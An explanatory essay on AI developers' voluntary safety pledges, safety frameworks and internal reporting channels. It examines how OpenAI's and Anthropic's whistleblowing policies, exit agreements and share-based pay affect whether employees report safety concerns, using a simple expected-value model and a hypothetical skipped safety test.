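# AI developers' safety pledges and internal reporting channels, and what they do for employees who speak up

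## What AI developers promise and how their staff can raise concerns

Companies that build advanced AI systems police their own conduct mainly through safety pledges, internal reporting channels and safety committees. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has all three, and several of its competitors have versions of them. Companies adopted most of these measures voluntarily, when few laws specified how to test a new system or when to hold one back.

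A safety pledge is a developer's public promise about how it will test, secure, release or halt its AI systems. It gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. A reporting policy is a company's written rules on how staff raise concerns, who investigates and how those who report are protected, so that employees know whom to tell and managers know which responses are forbidden. The policy usually comes with a hotline, which is a phone or web channel for staff reports, often run by a contractor. Hotlines usually allow anonymity; OpenAI calls its own the Integrity Line. A safety committee is a group of directors, executives or staff who review safety decisions within the company, so that someone outside the team working to a launch date reviews a finished model before its release.

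### Promises to governments and a company's own framework

In July 2023 seven companies made promises to the Biden administration. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. The companies agreed to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to share what they learn about dangers with one another and with governments, and to guard against theft of their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. They also agreed to reward outsiders who find flaws, make AI-generated sound and images recognisable, publish reports on what each model can and cannot do, study harms such as discrimination, and use AI on problems like cancer and climate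 change.

The promises were voluntary, and the document names no penalty for breaking them. Those about particular models covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of that summer. The companies meant the promises to last until regulation on the same subjects arrived. Eight more companies signed up that September, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the pledges "an important bridge to government action".

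The 2023 list offers employees very little. Its bounties and prizes are for third parties who report flaws. Apart from a general promise to empower trust and safety teams, it mentions a company's own staff mainly as a security risk, in the commitment to detect insider threats.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made a second set of promises, to the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu as well as the big American developers. Their commitments, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), went further than those of the White House group. Each company promised to set thresholds at which it would treat a model's danger as intolerable unless it could reduce the danger, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the danger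 below those thresholds. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The wording on openness is looser. Signatories agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in judging the risks, so a company could comply by reporting that none of them do.

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer states which risks it measures and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers a few categories of danger, including biological and chemical weapons, and sets two thresholds in each. In that category, a model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice, someone with only basic technical training, create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.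 A model reaches "Critical" if it could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then promises to have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached either threshold, and it brings in outside testers when it judges that a release warrants them.

These passages come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares such policies. METR is an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that a developer lets test its models or examine its safety practices. In December 2025 it counted twelve companies with a published framework, ten of them among the first sixteen signatories in Seoul. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine state when they would stop a release, and eight state when they would stop development.

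Pledges to governments differ from company frameworks mainly in who can change them. Samsung and OpenAI agreed to the same Seoul text and neither can rewrite it alone, whereas a company can revise its own framework. Anthropic (2023), the maker of the Claude models, released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and replaced it in February 2026 with what it called a comprehensive rewrite. METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4. Revising a framework is defensible because a test designed for the models of 2023 may measure nothing useful today, and the Seoul signatories promised to explain such changes publicly. But a company in difficulty can also change its promise and carry on as before.

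### Why employees matter

Employees see test results, incidents that never reach the news, and how the company decides to go ahead with a release, while outsiders see only the released model and whatever the company chooses to publish with it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article on the first published reporting policies, argues that insiders are probably the only way for the public or regulators to find out whether a company applies its voluntary standards. It adds that many of the gravest risks could appear before release, while a company is using a new model only internally, where customers and academics could not notice them.

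Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, wrote to the company's oversight bodies that "those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else" (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). The claim is at least plausible for Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR during an incident investigation, and for Balesni, who had worked on tests for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but they maintain that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who runs a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, read the episode as a warning against self-policing.

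An employee who raises a concern may still be wrong. A researcher may know one test in detail but little about the safeguards another team has added. OpenAI says it prefers ordinary discussion because judging a safety concern takes a lot of context. Transformer reports that executives also fear staff will give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

The harder problem is that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and much of what worries AI researchers is lawful. For example, a developer might promise a month of testing for dangerous capabilities and then release the model after a week. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, noting that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may clearly pose a risk and still violate no existing law. Thirteen current and former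 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had complained about this gap in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower law did not help the signatories because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

### Retaliation, protected disclosure and external accountability

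Retaliation is punishment of an employee for raising a concern, including dismissal, demotion and loss of pay or shares. For example, a nurse might tell the hospital that a ward is giving patients the wrong doses, then be assigned a month of night shifts in the next rota. The hospital may have had an innocent reason, which is why retaliation is often hard to prove. In its current reporting policy, OpenAI (2026) also counts subtler treatment, such as deliberately isolating someone who spoke up, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". The exception is reasonable but likely to cause disputes, because a bad review can be either honest feedback or retaliation.

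A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on its content, who makes it and who receives it. A bookkeeper at a listed company is likely to be protected when telling the US Securities and Exchange Commission about faked sales figures, but probably not when telling a newspaper that the firm's strategy is reckless. European law protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the employee reasonably believes that the public faces imminent danger.

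A company's promise not to retaliate is weaker than a legal ban. In its assessment *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Koch founded, warns that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly and the employment contract does not take those rights away. Contracts can also directly restrict speaking up. Non-disparagement agreements bar people from criticising a company, and OpenAI's use of them for departing staff caused a public row in 2024.

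External accountability means that people the company does not control, such as regulators, courts and independent auditors, can find out what it did and impose consequences. A restaurant's head chef should check the fridges every night, but external accountability comes from the city inspector, who can walk in and close the kitchen. An outside evaluator like METR provides only part of it, because it depends on the developer for access and cannot fine anyone.

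### How the channels and committees developed

Reporting channels for AI staff became public later than the first pledges. OpenAI (2026) dates its Integrity Line to April 2024. That October, after the row over its exit agreements, it became the first major AI company to publish its reporting policy. The three-page document listed AI safety as one of several kinds of possible misconduct, alongside privacy breaches and bribery (OpenAI, 2024). Anthropic published a policy in December 2025. It covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and, as AIWI pointed out, is not a complete whistleblowing policy; Anthropic had not published its separate rules for other misconduct. In January 2026 OpenAI replaced its policy with a thirteen-page version that gave AI safety concerns their own category. Anthropic published an expanded version of its policy in March.

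Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published nothing comparable by late January 2026, according to AIWI. A company can run a channel without publishing its rules. Microsoft, for example, tells staff in its safety framework that they can report concerns about the framework through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they like. But without published rules, an employee deciding whether to trust a channel, or an outsider trying to judge it, has much less information.

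California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also protects some of their employees who report serious dangers, though how many is contested. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Illinois and New York have passed AI safety laws that take effect at the start of 2027.

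Safety committees differ between developers. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards before major releases, and the board's Safety and Security Committee sits above it. Concerns raised through the Integrity Line may go to either body. G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, assigns safety oversight to four of its officers, including its chief lawyer. At Naver, the South Korean internet company, a working group chooses which risks to put before the board. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has delegated final decisions on safety to the chief scientist. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Since April 2026, the company has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, request outside review of its risk reports. This last arrangement allows limited involvement from outside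 the company, while the others leave decisions to employees or board members.

People disagree about whether pledges, hotlines and committees get safety problems fixed and protect those who report them, or mostly take the place of accountability to outsiders. OpenAI and others who favour internal channels say a concern should go first to colleagues, who have the context to judge it and the power to act on it early. Sayidali and colleagues argue that employees need a legal right to take such concerns outside the company, even when nobody has yet broken a law. Others say a pledge is worth little until the law makes it binding and someone outside the company can enforce it. The White House itself expected binding rules to follow when it described the voluntary commitments in 2023 as "only a first step".

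## How pledges and hotlines change an employee's decision to speak

A hotline does nothing until an employee decides to use it. Someone who has seen a worrying test result has to weigh the chance of getting the problem fixed against the chance of paying for having raised it. A short inequality captures most of that choice. The employee speaks if

qV > rL + c

where q is the chance that the report fixes the problem, V is what the fix is worth to the employee, r is the chance of punishment, L is the loss if punishment comes, and c is everything else the report costs, such as lost evenings and strained friendships. V needs some explaining, since a safer model puts no money in the employee's pocket. It is the most the employee would give up to see the problem fixed. A researcher who thinks a flaw could kill people will put V very high, and one who expects a week of bad headlines will not.

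Employees decide whether to speak up based on their own estimates of the benefits and risks. Even if a company knows that it never punishes anyone for a report, staff who think the risk of punishment is one in ten will act on that estimate.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose the fix is worth $500,000 (V) to an employee who would lose $1.8 million (L), mostly in shares, if punished, and whose other costs of speaking up come to $20,000 (c). The employee puts the chance of success at 0.3 and the chance of punishment at 0.1. Speaking up then has an expected benefit of 0.3 × $500,000 = $150,000 and an expected cost of 0.1 × $1.8 million + $20,000 = $200,000, so the employee keeps quiet. The table keeps V, L and c fixed and changes only the two probabilities.

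| Situation | q | r | qV | rL + c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report under the employee's own name | 0.3 | 0.10 | $150,000 | $200,000 | Silence |
| Company halves the risk of punishment | 0.3 | 0.05 | $150,000 | $110,000 | Speech |
| Anonymity halves the risk, but investigators cannot ask follow-up questions | 0.2 | 0.05 | $100,000 | $110,000 | Silence |
| Report under the employee's own name, citing a precise pledge | 0.45 | 0.10 | $225,000 | $200,000 | Speech |
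| Lower risk of punishment, but a committee that shelves reports | 0.1 | 0.05 | $50,000 | $110,000 | Silence |

With q at 0.3, this employee speaks up only if the risk r falls below about 7%. The possible loss L matters as much. At the original 10% risk, the same person would speak up if L were under $1.3 million. A company that pays its staff generously in shares therefore has to offer better protection than one that pays them less in shares to get the same report.

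The formula treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $1.8 million as a cost of $180,000. Most people whose savings are in a single company's shares would fear that risk more than a certain loss of $180,000, so they are more likely to stay silent than the table suggests. Conscience makes people more likely to speak, and some would report a danger regardless of the expected loss.

### When only five people knew

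Anonymity lowers r by making it harder to identify and punish the person who reported. How well it works depends on how many people could have made the report. A manager has little hope of guessing which of 500 employees who saw a test result called the hotline, but if only five saw it, a random guess has a one in five chance of being right.

Managers usually have some evidence about who made an anonymous report. For example, two of the five who knew might have pushed for the release, and a third might have been on leave that week. That leaves two suspects, so the manager's guess is right half the time. If a known reporter would face a 10% risk of punishment, the anonymous one faces 5%, the figure in the table's third row, and at that level the employee stays silent. An employee who objected in a meeting before using the hotline has almost no anonymity left, even though companies ask staff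 to raise concerns with colleagues first. The others who knew also come under suspicion, and a considerate person will count that as part of c.

The employee could be harder to identify if they left out the name of the test and the date, but an investigator would then have less to check and q would fall. The drop from 0.3 to 0.2 in the example is an assumption, and the actual drop will vary with the channel. q would fall less with a hotline contractor that passes questions back to an anonymous caller than with one that only takes a message.

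### What a pledge or a committee does to the odds of success

An employee who thinks a model needs more testing is offering an opinion, and a manager with a launch date can simply disagree. But if the company publicly promised a month of testing and cut it short, the employee can point to the promise and the dates, and an investigator without technical training can check the claim in an afternoon. The pledge therefore raises q, and in the table's fourth row that increase is enough to make the employee speak up with no change in the risk of punishment. However, citing the pledge may also raise r, because evidence of a broken public promise embarrasses a company more than a disagreement about testing does.

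Vague pledges give much less help. Nobody can show that a company has failed to test "appropriately".

A safety committee can raise or lower q. If it has the authority to delay a release and uses it, staff have a reason to bring it evidence. If it receives reports and no action follows, employees lower their estimate of q for the next problem too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, described something like this to The New York Times. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models before release. Kokotajlo said colleagues told him that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some staff believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said the board found out and did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft disputed this, and its spokesman said that the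 Indian tests used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4.

Kokotajlo also said he had urged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to put more effort into safety, and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. An employee who believed this account would set q low, whatever the truth about the board.

Staff with a low q can also leave. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of very advanced AI and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He described those who left as "sort of individually giving up", though he did not know everyone's reasons for certain. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record. Resigning spares an employee the risk of reporting, but the company loses someone who could have recognised the next problem.

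### OpenAI's exit agreements

The $1.8 million in the example is close to what Kokotajlo had at stake when he resigned in April 2024. According to the NZ Herald article, his vested shares, which he had already earned by working at the company, were worth roughly $1.7 million and made up the vast majority of his net worth. Under OpenAI's standard exit papers, he could keep them only if he signed.

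OpenAI's leaked exit papers (OpenAI, 2024) gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a general release or lose any vested units, the company's form of shares, which the employee had already earned. An employee who signed promised not to disparage OpenAI to any third party in a way calculated to harm its reputation, and to keep the terms secret forever from everyone except immediate family and a few professional advisers. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the shares and recover its legal fees. The employee also gave up retaliation and whistleblowing claims as far as the law allowed, and accepted private arbitration for any dispute.

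The release let former staff give information to state and federal agencies, but the people most worried about AI wanted to warn the public.

Kelsey Piper uncovered the agreements for Vox in May 2024. Her second article, which North County Cruisers reposted, described how OpenAI had applied them. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI pushed back when employees asked for more time to find a lawyer. Most signed. One employee refused and took legal advice. OpenAI then warned him instead that he would be unable to join future tender offers, the organised sales in which holders of a private company's shares can sell them for cash. Shares are of little use to an employee who can't sell them, so this threat kept L large without cancelling any of his.

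For a departing employee, the inequality looks much less favorable to speaking than it did in the worked example. The papers set out the loss in advance, so on their wording r was close to 1, and refusing to sign made sense only if qV exceeded the full value of the shares. A person with V at $500,000 would sign even if certain of success. Those who refuse will tend to be people who think the stakes are enormous. Kokotajlo, for example, put the chance that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. If that pattern is general, a large L distorts what the public hears, because the most alarmed employees speak while colleagues with more moderate worries, who might be easier to believe, take the shares and say nothing.

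Kokotajlo refused. In an online discussion that simeon_c started, he wrote that the equity he was giving up was probably about 85% of his family's wealth, and that he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, so refusing let him give his opinion of the company but not reveal what he had seen there.

OpenAI changed course within a week of the first Vox article. Altman apologised the day after it appeared, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published incorporation papers, dated April 2023, for the company that holds the shares. They contained such clauses and carried Altman's signature. OpenAI did not answer her question about the apparent contradiction. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from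 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. A CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles said the company also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and to release former staff from them, unless the clause bound both sides. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees. By OpenAI's account, Kokotajlo therefore kept his shares, and he went on to help organise the Right to Warn letter.

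If OpenAI is right that it never cancelled any units, nobody received that punishment in five years, yet most people signed. With $1.7 million at stake, an employee who thinks there is even a 5% chance that the company will follow through faces an expected loss of $85,000. A threat of this size can work without being carried out, so a record of no confiscations is poor evidence that staff felt free to talk.

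The reversal also left some of the company's powers in place, at least at first. According to Piper, the 2023 papers allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its sole discretion, and to choose who could take part in share sales. OpenAI said it expected former employees to keep selling at the same price as everyone else, but as of her article it had not promised never to exclude critics. Under the exit letter, units stop vesting on an employee's last day, so a dismissed employee loses all unvested units. Several dismissals since 2024, whose causes are in dispute, give colleagues a reason to set r above zero.

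The sums have stayed large. Quartz cites projections shared with investors that put OpenAI's stock-based pay at an average of $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A few very large awards could raise the average well above what a typical engineer receives.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is an example of speaking up when L is small. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and said publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. New staff usually have less to lose by speaking frankly than long-serving staff, but they have also had less time to see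 how a company behaves.

### What share-based pay does to the value of a fix

Owning shares can discourage an employee from reporting, even at a company that would never punish anyone. If the report delays a profitable product or becomes public, the employee's shares may lose value. The left side of the inequality becomes q(V − D), where D is the drop in the value of those shares if the report succeeds. The employee in the table's second row speaks up because the company has halved the risk of punishment. But if success would knock 10% off $1.8 million in shares, D is $180,000 and the left side falls from $150,000 to $96,000. This is less than the $110,000 on the right side, so the employee stays silent.

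Employees can still lose money by speaking up after they leave the company. In *‘I’m just stuck’*, Roytburg (2026) interviewed Andrew Ho, who had left OpenAI with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until some time after its stock-market listing. Ho was publicly arguing that AI companies were overvalued, which could reduce the value of a large part of his own wealth. His complaint was about business, not safety, but a former safety researcher with similar shares would face the same financial risk.

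The best-known evidence comes from accounting fraud. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined whether companies that misreport their finances give ordinary staff more stock options, and whether those options keep staff quiet. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it gains value only if the share price rises. Misreporting is usually meant to raise that price. According to Posner's (2016) summary, the study covered 784 shareholder class actions against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, and compared the companies with a control group and with their own behaviour in other years.

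While the misreporting went on, the companies granted rank-and-file employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% in the control group. They had granted 2.17% before it began, and granted 1.67% after it came to light. Among the offenders, companies with no whistleblower granted 2.44% during the violation, 78% more than the 1.37% granted by companies where an employee went to a regulator or the media. Staff at the companies without a whistleblower also held more options in total, covering 6.14% of shares compared with 3.47%.

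The figures are consistent with companies buying silence, but they cannot prove it. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence was circumstantial, because they could not observe why any employee spoke or kept quiet. In a published discussion of the paper, Richard Sloan agreed and found the evidence puzzling in several respects. Another possible explanation is that a fast-growing company might grant many options and also have cheerful, busy staff who never look closely at the accounts. The sample also includes only companies that shareholders sued, so it provides no evidence about frauds that stayed hidden.

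*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* gives a reason to expect the opposite effect. Employees who own stock should want to report fraud, because long-term shareholder wealth depends partly on stopping it before it grows. But the paper also cites Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), who found that unrestricted stock, which its owner is free to sell, made whistleblowing less likely. An AI researcher whose shares are locked up for years has a financial reason to prevent a disaster, while one who can sell next month benefits mainly from a successful next launch.

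The fraud study applies only partly to AI developers. It counted reports to regulators and the media, and did not measure whether staff used internal hotlines. Fraud is also illegal, and exposing it reliably hurts the share price, while a model's behaviour can worry an employee even if it is legal and reporting it may not affect the share price. But the options in the study averaged a few per cent of a company's shares, divided among its whole workforce. At AI developers, a single employee's holding can be worth more than a house, so I would be surprised if there were no effect there.

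### Why a developer may prefer a vague pledge

A precise pledge gives employees something to cite, but its precision also exposes the company to criticism if it breaks the pledge. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks developers' safety commitments, has argued that a public "wall of shame" for broken promises would discourage companies from making any promise specific enough to break. It could also rank companies in the wrong order, since a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some tends to be better than one that makes none.

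The developer's choice resembles the employee's. Suppose, again for illustration, that a precise pledge earns a company $10 million in trust from customers and officials, and a vague one earns $6 million. There is a 20% chance that the company will later want to break its word. Outsiders would catch a breach of the precise pledge 80% of the time and a breach of the vague one 10% of the time. If getting caught costs $20 million, the expected cost is $3.2 million for the precise pledge and $0.4 million for the vague one, so the precise pledge comes out ahead, by $6.8 million to $5.6 million. If getting caught costs $60 million, the vague pledge comes out ahead, by $4.8 million to $0.4 million.

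The example's weak point is that it holds the chance of a breach at 20% whatever the penalty. A heavier penalty should make a company try harder to keep its promise. It also makes the promise more believable, which should increase what the company earns by giving it. Stein-Perlman's argument is most convincing when a developer cannot predict what it will want to do in a year, as is often the case for AI developers. The argument also assumes that vagueness has no downside. If customers or regulators penalized a company for promising nothing they could check, the advantage of being vague would shrink.

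A gentler scorecard might help. It would give one grade to a company that has promised nothing, a better one to a company that has made a promise, and the best to a company that has kept its promise. Stein-Perlman considers this progress but doubts it is enough, because nearly all existing commitments are weak or vague and promises about the future are easy to make. He worries less about clear violations than about companies that behave unsafely while complying with an undemanding policy, and he would rather judge companies by what they do.

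He still sees value in pledges, however. In a post on his site, AI Lab Watch, he argues that a developer that identifies a good safety measure should announce it as well as carry it out, because the announcement makes the company more likely to follow through and encourages others to copy it. He also recommends conditional commitments. A developer that will not promise to pause under all circumstances could promise to pause if a specified warning sign appears, or if its main competitors give assurances that they will pause too. Such a pledge restricts the developer little while the danger is absent, and an employee who sees the warning sign can quote the pledge's exact wording.

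## The case for raising concerns inside the company

An employee who can point to a broken pledge still needs someone to report it to, and developers would prefer that person to be a colleague. Suppose a team is due to spend five days testing whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company brings the launch forward by a week, and the team's manager marks the test as done because the previous model passed it. On Monday, an engineer finds the test log empty, with the model due to be released on Friday.

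### Why developers want to hear it first

The engineer could be mistaken. Perhaps another team ran the test on its own machines, or replaced it with a better one and forgot to update the log. A colleague with access to the records can find out in an hour. A state official would have to learn what the test measures, request the log and wait for the company's lawyers to reply, and by then customers would be using the model. A false alarm inside the company also wastes only an hour of a colleague's time, whereas the same mistake in a newspaper hurts the company, and the engineer too once the correction appears.

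If the engineer is right, the people best placed to postpone Friday's launch work in the same building. The chance that a report fixes the problem, q in the earlier inequality, should be highest when the report reaches someone who can act before the release. Transformer argues that a good channel also benefits companies, because it lets them deal with problems early and makes staff less inclined to leak documents.

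Secrecy matters more in AI than in most businesses. The results of a biological weapons test show which dangerous questions a model answers well, and an internal report can include them in full. OpenAI cites US national security as a reason for holding current and former staff to confidentiality agreements about trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. The need for secrecy is a strong argument against publishing test results, but a weaker one against telling a regulator, who can also keep a secret. It is weaker still in the engineer's case, because knowing that nobody ran a test would help a terrorist or a competitor very little.

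Most employees seem to want to raise concerns internally first anyway. Three-quarters of the people who won awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to get the problem fixed at work, according to a 2021 report that AIWI's *AI Companies* cites in calling on developers to publish their policies. The share among all employees who raise concerns is probably higher, since those whose employers fix the problem have no reason to contact the Commission. But the award winners who tried this still went to the Commission, so their internal attempts had not been enough. Similarly, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes in Transformer that almost all of them had tried an official channel without success before they approached the press or legislators.

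### The skipped test at OpenAI

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns covers everyone who provides services to the company, including employees, interns and contractors. They do not need proof, because OpenAI protects reports made in good faith, which means reasonably believing that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. The policy does not protect reports that the person making them knows to be false or misleading.

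OpenAI would like her to raise the matter in ordinary discussion first, for example with her manager or at a launch meeting, but her manager is the person who ticked the box. She can go to the Compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance runs the line, so the same people will handle her report either way.

What happens next depends on whether OpenAI classifies the incident as misconduct or as an AI safety concern, and the engineer cannot know on Monday which it is. The company counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, along with any breach of the law. It lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, its safety framework, as an example of an AI safety concern, intentional or not. If the framework called for the test and the manager knowingly recorded a false result, that looks like misconduct. If the manager honestly thought the old result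 was good enough, it looks like a safety concern, unless the lapse also broke California's SB 53.

OpenAI investigates misconduct reports and aims to acknowledge them within two business days, in this case by Wednesday. After checking for conflicts of interest, the company assigns an investigator, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or one of the security teams. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy, then takes the findings to partners such as HR and to "the appropriate manager" to decide the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious. Unless circumstances are unusual, the engineer gets an update within 30 days, which could be almost four weeks after the launch.

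OpenAI reviews AI safety concerns but expressly says these reviews are not formal investigations. Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If so, they can leave the decision where it is. Otherwise they can take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells the employee who raised the concern when the review ends and shares the outcome "to the extent appropriate". The two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the misconduct procedure.

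The safety review is therefore mainly a check on who decided and what they knew. If the head of the launch knew about the missing test and accepted the risk, Compliance could find the process sound, and the model would launch without the test. This is partly reasonable, because compliance officers are poorly placed to overrule biologists on whether an old result carries over to a new model. But someone who reports a skipped test usually wants it run, and the policy doesn't provide for holding a launch in the meantime. Even a referral to the Safety Advisory Group might not settle the matter, because OpenAI's leaders can override the group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, recommends removing that power.

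OpenAI shares a reporter's name only with a few people who need it. If the engineer reports anonymously, the company has no access to metadata that could identify her, and it can send her questions through the line without learning who she is. This helps with the problem in the earlier example, where investigators could not ask an anonymous reporter anything further. Someone could still guess who she is if only four other people could have opened the log. OpenAI also bans retaliation against her and anyone who helps her or takes part in an investigation, and staff who retaliate can lose their jobs.

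She may go to an outside authority at any time without telling OpenAI. The policy's examples include federal regulators, law enforcement agencies, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline, but not journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. OpenAI classes unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct, so an engineer who told a reporter about the empty log could face an investigation herself. In the European Union, however, the law may protect staff who go public if they have already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time.

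### How OpenAI's policy changed in 2026

The engineer would have had a harder time in most respects under the October 2024 policy.

| Point | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main contact | Manager, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line, with questions about the policy going to Legal | Compliance, which runs the Integrity Line and oversees reviews |
| Worry about a launch decision, with no alleged misconduct | Goes to the team in charge of the subject | Compliance reviews a safety concern with experts and can escalate it |
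| Deadlines | None | Two business days and 30 days, for misconduct only |
| Feedback | Case by case, if the reporter gave a name | An outcome or a notice that the review has ended |
| Check for retaliation afterwards | None | Possible contact 30 to 45 days after some misconduct cases close |
| Trying to identify an anonymous reporter | Expressly forbidden | No express ban |
| Staff doing their own investigation | OpenAI asks them not to | No such request |

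The old rule on launch decisions was probably the worst feature for someone in the engineer's position, because unless she alleged misconduct, OpenAI could have sent her concern back to the people who had skipped the test. The ban on unmasking anonymous reporters was worth keeping. Without it, a manager who tried to identify the caller might still break the newer rule against retaliation, but someone would have to argue that the search itself was retaliation.

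AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy with outside specialists and sent OpenAI thirteen recommendations. Its preliminary assessment of the new version was that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. AIWI welcomed the separate category for AI safety and the larger role for Compliance, the latter because a company's lawyers have a duty to protect the company. It also praised the new deadlines, though these would not help the engineer if OpenAI treated her report as a safety concern. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so it is hard to establish how much AIWI influenced the result.

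Most of the gaps AIWI found concern what happens when a reporter is unhappy with the answer. The policy has no appeal procedure and gives the engineer no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. It does not explain how independent Compliance is from executives. The policy's promise to seek consent before revealing a reporter's identity covers only staff in the EU. AIWI also found no commitment to several SB 53 requirements, such as monthly updates to the reporter, quarterly reports to directors and a separate procedure when the accused is a senior leader. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but an employee cannot tell from the policy.

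### The skipped test at Anthropic

Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the engineer must first work out whether the missing test is one. This was easier under the first version of the framework, which relied more on tests and intervals set in advance. In 2024, Anthropic listed a round of evaluations finished three days late among its own shortfalls. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes analyses of its models' risks and lets its own experts choose much of the evidence. If it published an analysis citing a result from a test that nobody ran, the breach would be fairly clear. If the experts had decided that they could judge the model without the test, there might be no breach, and she would have to turn to Anthropic's separate rules on other misconduct.

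If the engineer is unsure whether she has seen a violation, she can ask informally through a pathway added in the expanded policy of March 2026. An informal conversation does not start an investigation. This rule is useful because people will ask more freely if a question does not set off a formal inquiry into a colleague. But the engineer might mention the empty log to someone informally and wrongly believe that she has reported it. At OpenAI, managers must promptly pass on any concern they hear.

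She has to file a report to get an investigation, either under her own name or anonymously. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but AIWI thought it also seemed to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models, so an outside tester who noticed the missing result might be able to use the channel too.

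The Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports and also approves releases, so the officer may have approved the launch that the engineer is complaining about. Under the December 2025 policy, a report about the officer went to Anthropic's president. The current framework goes further by letting staff choose between recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and by requiring that at least one board member receive any report about the officer's conduct.

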